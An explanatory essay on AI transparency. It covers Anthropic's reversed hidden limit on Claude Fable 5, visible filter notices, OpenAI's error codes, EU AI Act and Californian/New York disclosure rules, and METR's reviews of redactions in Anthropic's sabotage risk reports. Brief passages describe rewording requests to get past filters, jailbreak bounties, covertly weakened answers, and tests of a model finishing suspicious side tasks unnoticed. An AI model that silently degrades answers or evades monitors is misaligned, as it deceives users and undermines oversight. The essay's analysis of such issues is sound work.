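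Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting past a filter. Somebody who can see which attempts fail needs 14 tries for a better-than-even chance of success. To make this harder, the provider widens the filter to also catch requests that merely resemble the forbidden one, many of which are harmless. If the provider instead hides which answers the filter has changed, the same person gets 14 answers and has to work out which of them, if any, were left alone. The provider can then use a narrower filter.

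This advantage is real, but it was probably smaller in this case than the argument implies. Anthropic had announced the limit in the system card, so anyone it was aimed at knew to look for it. The answers were also fairly easy to test. A rival laboratory that asks for faster training code can time the code or compare it with what Opus 4.8 produces. The laboratory might still misjudge a subtle weakening if it had never seen Fable's best work on such problems. A student with a laptop would have much more trouble because she can't afford to run the test.

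Anthropic's visible cybersecurity filter also shows that such filters can be hard to beat, even on a subject where attackers have strong incentives. In more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's defence is mainly an argument about how soon it could release the model, and the company more or less presented it that way.

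The purpose of the limit also affects how much secrecy it could justify. In the revised card, Anthropic cites the danger of speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards, and notes that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a further reason from a spokesperson, that the company didn't want Claude to help adversaries of the United States improve their chips. Secrecy might help against a foreign chip designer, but it is a strange way to enforce a contract, because a customer who has misunderstood the terms can't correct her behaviour if nobody tells her she has broken them.

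### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so an open notice would not have satisfied them. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while withholding that help from everyone else, which would increase its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about the effect on people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

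Others objected to the concealment. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that the limit would affect few users, but raises the concern that they include people who help the public understand AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers also worried they had paid for answers from a covertly limited model.

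The most practical objection is that users can't report mistakes they can't see. If Fable openly sends a harmless question about chip design to Opus 4.8, the user can complain, and Anthropic can use the complaint to improve the classifier. If Fable gives her a worse answer without telling her, she'll probably blame the model or her own prompt. Anthropic could still review a sample of flagged requests for errors, but its reviewers would have to guess what each user intended. Anthropic claimed "very few false positives" but gave no figure, and without complaints, outsiders had no independent way to test the claim.

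Hidden limits also give users reason to doubt answers that the limits didn't affect. Language models often give mediocre answers for ordinary reasons, but once a researcher knows that the provider sometimes deliberately weakens answers, she has to consider that explanation whenever her work is close to the restricted subject. She can't rule it out by asking the model, which may have no information about the limits, or by checking the model's name.

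A provider could also extend a hidden limit without anyone noticing. When a visible filter starts to catch more requests, users see more notices and complain. If Anthropic had widened its hidden limit from 0.03% of traffic to 0.3%, customers might have noticed a general decline, but they would have had trouble telling it apart from faults like those that affected Claude Code in the spring. There is no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this, but customers would have had to take its word that it hadn't widened the limit.

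### The reversal and its cost

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman. From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. On 11 June the company revised the system card and listed the changes at the front.

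The restriction stayed. Willison welcomed the new notices but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

Anthropic also warned that "users may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers, but didn't estimate how many. The filters that were visible from the start show that a broad filter can annoy users. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable fall back for most biology and chemistry questions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later in the year, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* still listed frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among users' complaints about Fable. In one of Anthropic's programming tests, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safety refusal.

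These figures and complaints don't measure the downside of making the fourth filter visible. They mostly concern filters on other subjects, which Anthropic made broad partly so that it could release Fable sooner. Comparing the hidden limit's 0.03% with the launch post's "less than 5%" isn't useful either, because the first is a share of traffic and the second is a share of sessions.

### A million requests

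Suppose that a service receives a million requests, that 200 of them really are attempts to do the forbidden work, and that the hidden filter flags 300. The 300 corresponds to Anthropic's 0.03%. The other numbers are assumptions to illustrate what the trade-off depends on.

| | Narrow hidden filter | Broad visible filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 300 | 2,000 |
| Forbidden requests caught, out of 200 | 180 | 190 |
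| Harmless requests affected | 120 | 1,810 |
| Harmless requests whose senders get a notice | 0 | 1,810 |

The visible filter affects about 15 times as many harmless requests as the hidden one. The visible filter flags fewer than two in every thousand harmless requests, but forbidden requests are so rare that nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. The hidden filter is clearly better on a simple count of errors.

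The errors differ in how much time they waste, though. If each person who sees a notice loses ten minutes rewording the request or checking the weaker model's answer, the visible filter wastes 18,100 minutes of harmless users' time in all. The hidden filter wastes less only if its 120 silent errors each waste less than about two and a half hours on average. A slightly worse summary of a paper may waste no time, while faulty training code could waste a week and a good deal of computing time.

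The calculation also has to include people whose requests the hidden filter never affected. Suppose 40,000 of the million requests come from machine-learning researchers, and 5% of those, or 2,000, get a disappointing answer for ordinary reasons. If the researchers spend ten minutes checking each of these answers for signs of interference, they lose 20,000 minutes, which is already more than the visible filter wastes. If they check only a quarter of them, they lose 5,000 minutes, and the hidden filter wastes less time overall than the visible one as long as each of its silent errors wastes less than about 109 minutes.

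The visible filter should improve faster than the hidden one, because only its errors produce complaints that the provider can learn from. On the optimistic assumption that these complaints help the provider halve the visible filter's false positives every month, they would fall from 1,810 to about 113 after four months, fewer than the hidden filter's 120.

Different assumptions could reverse the result. A hidden filter looks better if its errors are trivial, if few people worry about it, and if a visible one would let many more dangerous requests through once users had probed it. Anthropic presumably had internal figures for some of this, but it published only the estimate of traffic and organisations. A provider that wants to defend a hidden limit should at least publish its error rate and estimate how much each error harms the user.

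### What Anthropic's customers see now

In Anthropic's own apps, Fable automatically falls back to another model, and the user gets a notice naming that model. The API returns a refusal by default. If the refusal arrives before the model has written anything, whether the customer pays for it depends on which of Anthropic's five named categories the refusal falls under.

| Category | What it covers | Charge before any output? |
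|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware or with exploiting software flaws | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Attempts to get the model's internal reasoning written out | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Refusals without a category are also free if the model hasn't started writing. Once it has started, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the category.

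Anthropic reserves the charges for categories with low volumes of false positives, and as of September 2026 `frontier_llm` was one of them. Anthropic therefore considered false positives in this category low with a visible filter, although in the June dispute it had argued that it needed a hidden limit to keep them low.

That weakens the original defence, though it doesn't refute it. Anthropic may have needed those three months to improve the classifier. The volume could also be low because few people ask about the subject, and the error rate among those who do could still be high. Much depends on what Anthropic counts as an error. `Bio` is on the same list, although harmless biology questions were a common source of complaints about Fable. If Anthropic wants a filter to catch most advanced biology, it may not count catching a harmless question as an error, though the user who asked it would.

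The response marks a fallback with an entry that has three fields. `from` names the model that declined, `to` names the model that continued, and `trigger` gives the category of the refusal. The usage figures also list every attempt, including those that failed. A researcher can use this information to set aside answers from a substitute model and report how many there were.

In this system, only a safety classifier can trigger a fallback. If the requested model is overloaded, the customer gets an error instead. A customer who sees a fallback entry can therefore be sure that the cause was safety rather than capacity. In Schmalbach's schema, she couldn't tell which it was from the word "fallback".

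Customers still have to read the record carefully. When a service streams an answer, it sends the text in pieces, and the first message names the model. If a classifier triggers a switch from Fable to Opus partway through, software that saves only the first message will attribute the whole answer to Fable, although Opus wrote the end. The correct name is in the fallback entry and the final usage figures.

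Anthropic doesn't publish the scores, thresholds or default routing for each model, or how often each category catches harmless requests. It tells customers not to build software around the wording of its explanations, because the wording may change.

All these notices go to the customer who sends the request. If the housing charity's app receives a refusal or a fallback entry, the tenant learns about it only if the charity has designed the app to tell her. Anthropic's change of policy therefore guaranteed notices to people who use its own apps, but only made them possible for people who use apps built by others.

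### OpenAI's notices and error codes

OpenAI introduced a different arrangement for Codex and its API with GPT-5.6. When its automated systems detect a possible risk in a request about cybersecurity or biology, they run a further check, and a Codex user sees a message that the request "requires additional safety checks". The answer continues if it passes the check; otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI planned the same messages for ChatGPT.

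While the check runs, Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable, and the user decides whether to accept. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". This is a clear improvement on February, though the promise does not cover other ways a service might change models.

The new messages don name the subject that triggered the check, as some older ones did by mentioning "possible cybersecurity risk" or "possible biological safety risk". They also don't show whether the check was triggered by the current request or by the account's recent history. That can be confusing, because after enough suspicious requests OpenAI may temporarily check everything from the account. A security engineer who tested her company's server on Monday could find that Codex takes longer over an ordinary spreadsheet script on Tuesday,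 with nothing in the message to link the delay to Monday's test.

A user can mark an answer as a mistake, but this doesn't lift the checks on her account. If OpenAI keeps blocking her harmless work, it asks her to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. A route receipt would contain much the same details.

Businesses that use OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models through the API face stricter rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that when suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds", the company may temporarily withdraw access, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds. For customers whose data it doesn't retain, it may also block individual requests with the same code, sometimes partway through an answer. Customers can tell from the code that a cybersecurity rule is responsible,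 but not whether one request has failed or they have lost access.

If a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. One employee's penetration test could then stop the work of colleagues who have never sent a request about security, and they would see only `cyber_policy`. A customer who thinks the cutoff is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

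## Giving each reader the right version

An employee who sees only `cyber_policy` mainly needs to know whom to ask for help. Her administrator needs to know which account caused the cutoff, and an investigator who suspects that OpenAI cuts off customers unfairly would also want the thresholds. Schmalbach would keep one record for all of them and hide different fields from each reader, because some fields that are harmless in an internal log can do damage if shown publicly.

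### One fallback, four versions

Schmalbach describes three tiers. End users would see the public tier, which has labels that help them interpret an answer. Developers and administrators would see the operational tier, which has the facts they need to debug and run a product. Auditors would see the audit tier, which has the most complete record, including the reasons for hiding fields from everyone else.

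Suppose a software company builds a programming assistant on a provider's API and sells it to a bank. An engineer at the bank asks the assistant to explain malware she found on a server. A safety classifier flags the request, and an older model answers it. The table applies Schmalbach's rules to this case.

| Reader | What the reader sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| End user (the engineer) | "Fallback occurred" and "safety restriction applied" | Scores, thresholds, the chain of providers |
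| Developer (the software company) | The request ID, the model that answered or its general class, whether the answer was complete, a broad reason for the fallback | Details that would help someone get past the filter, routing weights, pricing rules |
| Administrator (the bank's IT department) | How often fallbacks and safety flags occur, and any pattern of suspicious probing | Exact routes in exported logs, unless the bank has strict access controls |
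| Auditor | The full record where the rules allow it, the policy behind the flag, evidence of who had access, and the fields hidden from others | Routing formulas and hidden reasoning |

The engineer would learn less than in Anthropic's own apps, which name the substitute model. The bank's administrator would mostly see totals, which gives the engineer some privacy. But a report of "suspicious probing" could still single her out, because she studies malware for work.

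Her copy of the record would also show that something is missing. An entry in Schmalbach's format might look like this:

```
"redactions": [
  { "field": "safety.category",
    "reason": "safety",
    "visible_to": ["developer", "auditor"] }
]
```

She can tell from this that the provider recorded a category and hid it for safety reasons. The third line, `visible_to`, presumably lists the readers who can still see the category, but the schema doesn't define the field, so another provider could use it to list the readers who see the notice. The field is also optional.

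The investigator's access is uncertain too. Schmalbach would let auditors review safety-sensitive fields in a controlled environment, but he doesn't say whether those fields include the threshold, which his general rules keep out of the record. He also doesn't say who appoints the auditor or what happens if the provider refuses to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that different readers want different information. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026) reports a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers. End users prioritized sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was, while developers and policymakers cared more about training data, independent audits and effects on society. End users also reported the largest gaps between the information they considered important and what they could get, and only 32% of them had ever opened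 a model card. Google funded the work, and the survey didn't test whether people make better decisions with the information they asked for. Still, the low use of model cards suggests that a label next to the answer will reach more users than a document on another page.

### What the AI Act requires for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act also gives different readers different versions, but it names the readers in law and gives some of them powers to demand their version. Part of it covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the current text, which requires three versions:

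- **For authorities:** technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing. The provider gives it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (Article 53(1)(a)).
- **For companies that build on the model:** enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. The provider may protect its trade secrets (Article 53(1)(b)).
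- **For the public:** a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)).

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, released in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has boxes next to each item that indicate who should receive it. Companies that build on the model are supposed to get their items from the provider without asking. Authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office, state a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

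The form gives some facts more precisely to some readers than to others. The table shows this for an imaginary model with 270 billion parameters (also called weights).

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 270 billion parameters | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens | About 20 trillion | Nothing |
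| Training time | 80 days, plus the total for each type of chip | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Computation for training | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | About 10²⁵ | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to protect a training recipe. A competitor could learn a lot from the exact ratio of data to parameters, while a company that builds a chatbot on the model rarely needs it. The top range for size is very wide, though, because it starts at one trillion parameters and has no upper limit.

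Some of the other choices are harder to justify. Providers have to describe how they looked for bias in their training data, but under the form, only authorities receive that description. A company that makes recruitment software would find it useful too. The recommended lengths for written answers add up to about 2,700 words for the AI Office and about 1,100 for companies that build on the model.

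Like a model card, the form describes a model, not what happened to a request. It has an item for the names of the publicly available versions but none for routers, fallback or safety classifiers.

### The public summary of training content

The public summary is meant to help people such as authors and publishers find out whether a provider may have used their work. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline".

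The template divides training data by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawling, user data, synthetic data (which other models generate) and anything else. Providers are asked for names that a rights holder could act on, including the websites they crawled and their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages). For example, a publisher that knows a crawler's name can block it.

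The template is much vaguer about quantities. Providers choose from broad size bands, which Maynard ranks from one to three in *EU AI Act training transparency*. A competitor can therefore learn roughly where the data came from, but not the exact mix. Maynard notes that this limits what anyone can learn from a single summary, and argues that the summaries are more useful when compared.

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, and providers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI had published only a very brief description of the training data for GPT-5, and Google had done the same for Gemini 3. By mid-2026, when Maynard updated his dataset, he had found completed templates for eleven models from seven providers. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the template.

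The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that "many additional providers" had published summaries. By early December the lab had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The deadline probably helped, though companies also released many new models during those months.

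The group grades the summaries by a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed. It gives one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. By December it had graded 64 summaries, and 27 of them got D+ or lower for usefulness. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
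|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In August the AI Accountability Lab listed specific problems with the summaries. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but did not say which version, so nobody could look up the pages it contained. Mistral and some others did not name their crawlers. Some answers were too vague to use, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain measure to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather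 than with the model's documentation.

In *Grok 4.5 AI Act training data*, Maynard found that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, and that Microsoft sometimes wrote prose where the template called for a yes or no. xAI had by then published a summary for Grok 4.5, although it hadn't signed the Code of Practice.

Trade secrecy could explain some of these gaps, since a list of crawled websites might show a competitor where to find good data. But secrecy is a poor reason to leave out a crawler's name, because a crawler normally sends its name to every website it visits. The good grades show that a provider can complete the template in detail. This is probably easier for developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which publish their models openly and have less to lose by naming their data.

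The grades reflect the group's own standards, so a C doesn't mean a provider broke the law. The group also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the models may be variants that an existing summary covers. The group says the AI Office was investigating compliance in 2026. Outsiders can't grade the documentation forms in the same way, because the fullest version goes only to authorities, who must keep it confidential.

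### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to Schmalbach's record. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk system a deployer.

These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them. The earlier dates in the table come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

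| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Documentation and public summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| 78 | Authorities keep what they receive confidential | 2 August 2025 |
| 12 | High-risk systems record events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13 | Providers give deployers instructions and enough information to interpret the output | The same |
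| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same |
| 26 | Deployers follow the instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell certain people that they use the system | The same |

Providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 53, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

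Many high-risk systems will have longer to comply than the table suggests. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system on the market before the new rules apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In November 2027, an employer could therefore buy a tool that ranks job applicants and use it for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. It isn't obvious whether a new model behind a moving alias would count as a significant design change.

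The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* mostly gives the purposes of the logs and not their fields. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Only certain biometric identification systems have a list of minimum contents:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
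- the people who checked the result

For a hiring tool, someone has to work out which events matter. A fallback to a different model probably matters, because that model could rank the same applicants differently. But the article doesn't mention fallback or model versions, so a company could interpret it more narrowly.

A complete technical log can still miss the cause of a bad decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures arise from how people and the system interact, such as when it is unclear who should check its output. If a recruiter approves every ranking without reading it, a log of model versions and errors will look normal. The paper proposes that companies also record these interactions. Those records would help an investigator, but they would also show in detail how each recruiter works.

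### When the log belongs to another company

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model, and an employer uses it to rank applicants. Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the software company and the employer to keep only the logs "under their control". If the model provider switches to another model, the only record of the switch may be in the provider's own logs, which those two articles don't require it to keep. The software company could save the name of the model that answered if the API returns it.

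Article 25(4) partly fills this gap by requiring the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access the maker needs. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaches of this rule. The agreement could require the model provider to report the version and any fallback for each request. But Article 25 is among the postponed rules, and a small software company may have little bargaining power with a large model provider.

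The employer may also have trouble finding its own logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have rules about how long to keep records, but often can't prove that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for an applicant who learns only later that others like her were rejected.

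The applicant gets the least information of anyone in this chain. Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. Neither article entitles her to see the log. If the system isn't high-risk, as with the housing charity's chatbot, these duties don't apply. The charity may have received useful information from the model provider under Article 53, but that article doesn't require the charity to pass any of it on to the tenant.

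### Authorities as readers

The public gets less information partly because authorities are supposed to examine the rest on its behalf. Article 78 makes it safer for companies to show authorities their secrets by requiring authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Authorities can ask for a model's documentation again later, because companies that sign the Code of Practice keep it for at least ten years (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

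Other public bodies can get access through these authorities. Under the amended Article 77, a body that enforces equality law can ask the authority supervising a high-risk system for the documents it needs. The authority has to request them from the company where necessary. This could help the rejected applicant more than any notice to her, because an equality body can look for patterns across many applicants.

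All of this depends on authorities having enough staff with the right skills. According to the amendment, EU countries were late in setting up their supervision. The amendment also adds to the AI Office's work by making it solely responsible for most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The new Article 64(3) promises the office "adequate resources" but gives no figure and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process. The office may hire outside experts and auditors for this work and can recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

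Checking the documentation is harder than reading it. An official could read 2,700 words in 15 minutes, but would need engineers, and probably access to the provider's systems, to check whether a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

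## Marking what has been removed from a published document

Under the AI Act, an official can ask for the full document, but a journalist who reads a company's published risk report sees only what the company left in. If the company marks and explains each gap, she can judge how much the missing text matters, even though she can't check it.

### Three ways to withhold a sentence

Suppose a provider's internal risk report contains the sentence "Our biology filter missed 4% of test attacks, most of them in languages other than English." The provider has a fair reason not to publish it, because an attacker could use it to choose which language to write in. The table shows three ways to withhold it.

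| What the provider does | What the journalist sees | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sentence out | Nothing | Nothing, not even that the provider ran the test |
| Blacks it out | A black bar one line long | The provider is hiding something about the filter |
| Blacks it out and adds a note | "One sentence on the filter's miss rate, removed for public safety. An outside evaluator, named here, has read it and agrees that it doesn't change our conclusions." | What kind of fact is missing, why, and whom to ask about it |

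Every report leaves out some of what a company knows, but readers can't object to a gap they don't know about. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a complaint that Facebook let employers show job adverts only to men. The people who had missed the adverts were hard to find because, as their lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

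A black bar gives the journalist something to ask about, but if she distrusts the company, she may imagine a figure much worse than 4%. The note leaves her less to guess. The evaluator's name is the most useful part of the note, because without it she has only the company's word for the description and the reason. With the name, she can find out who paid the evaluator and whether the company could edit what the evaluator wrote.

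### The redaction entry in a route receipt

The redaction entry in Schmalbach's route receipt, like the one for the bank engineer's malware question, is a short version of this note. It names the hidden field, the reason and, optionally, the readers who may see the field. He wants hidden fields marked because silence "leaves the record ambiguous". The reason must be one of seven values: `privacy`, `security`, `safety`, `trade_secret`, `contractual`, `not_collected` or `not_applicable`. The value `not_collected` is especially useful in a risk report, because readers could otherwise assume that a company that never measured its filter's miss rate was keeping the figure secret.

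A receipt must include a list of redactions, but the list can be empty, so a provider could set the fallback field to "redacted", give no reason and still pass the automatic check. The entry itself gives only the type of reader who may see the field, such as an auditor. It doesn't name a particular organisation or show whether anyone has looked. That is probably enough for one request among millions, but a published risk report needs to name the organisation.

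### What California and New York require

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months after his working group published its report. The law covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

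Section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

It can also redact them to comply with federal or state law. This list of grounds is shorter than Schmalbach's. A promise of confidentiality to a supplier isn't a ground in itself, and privacy is one only where another law protects it.

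The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. This qualification is necessary because a precise description can reveal the secret, but it also allows a company to be vague. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 doesn't expressly give anyone the right to demand the full text. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over breaches, for up to $1 million per violation, and only against the larger developers. To read what was removed, the Attorney General would have to use general powers of investigation or ask a court. The law also doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the full text, so a company can comply by describing what it removed and giving a reason, without anyone else checking either.

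The rule also doesn't cover omissions. The larger developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in a transparency report, and a company that writes a less detailed summary has less to redact. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Under that version of the RAISE Act, the state's attorney general and homeland security division could have demanded a developer's safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them. Developers would have had to keep the full text for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended Act largely follows California's, including its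 approach to redaction, but has a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, at $3 million.

New York's Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Until a court hears a case, nobody will know how strictly to read "necessary" or how much description is enough.

### Five redactions in one risk report

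Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented examples of redaction, because an outside organisation has compared their public and private versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

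Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions, each with a footnote. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, METR judged them by four criteria:

- Scope is the kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification is whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.
- Balance is whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
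- Materiality is whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels, though it said one passage was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Overall, it found that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, and that the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

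By METR's account, then, a reader could safely ignore the five gaps. Anthropic had also left out some facts without marking the omissions, and these mattered more. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers led it to drop or soften several objections. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found those no more worrying than the rest. Because of this and other details, METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor.

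Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in one of its tests, which measured how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model probably performed worse on it than Anthropic had reported. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model but slightly worrying about the other experiments, which might also have had undetected faults. The public knows about the problem only because METR mentioned it.

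The number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how much a company is withholding, because a report can also rely on unpublished evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

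METR had to make similar choices in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies. It used what it calls "qualified" redaction statements depending on whether it considered the missing information relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective judgment. The report also omits, without a qualified statement or any other note, some details that supported its main claims. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected the project's design. For instance, it offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without public notice.

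### What the public learned in November

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

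METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

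Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. SB 53's rule on redactions covers only documents that developers publish to comply with that law, so METR relied on its agreement with Anthropic, which let it disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

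The public still learned a good deal. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The published evidence included Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

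The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have made the headline number much more precise, because METR's overall range is about as wide as the published interval. It may have mattered more for predicting what happens next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR reported finding none that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers have to trust that finding, as well as METR's reading of the internal data on training and computing power.

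METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

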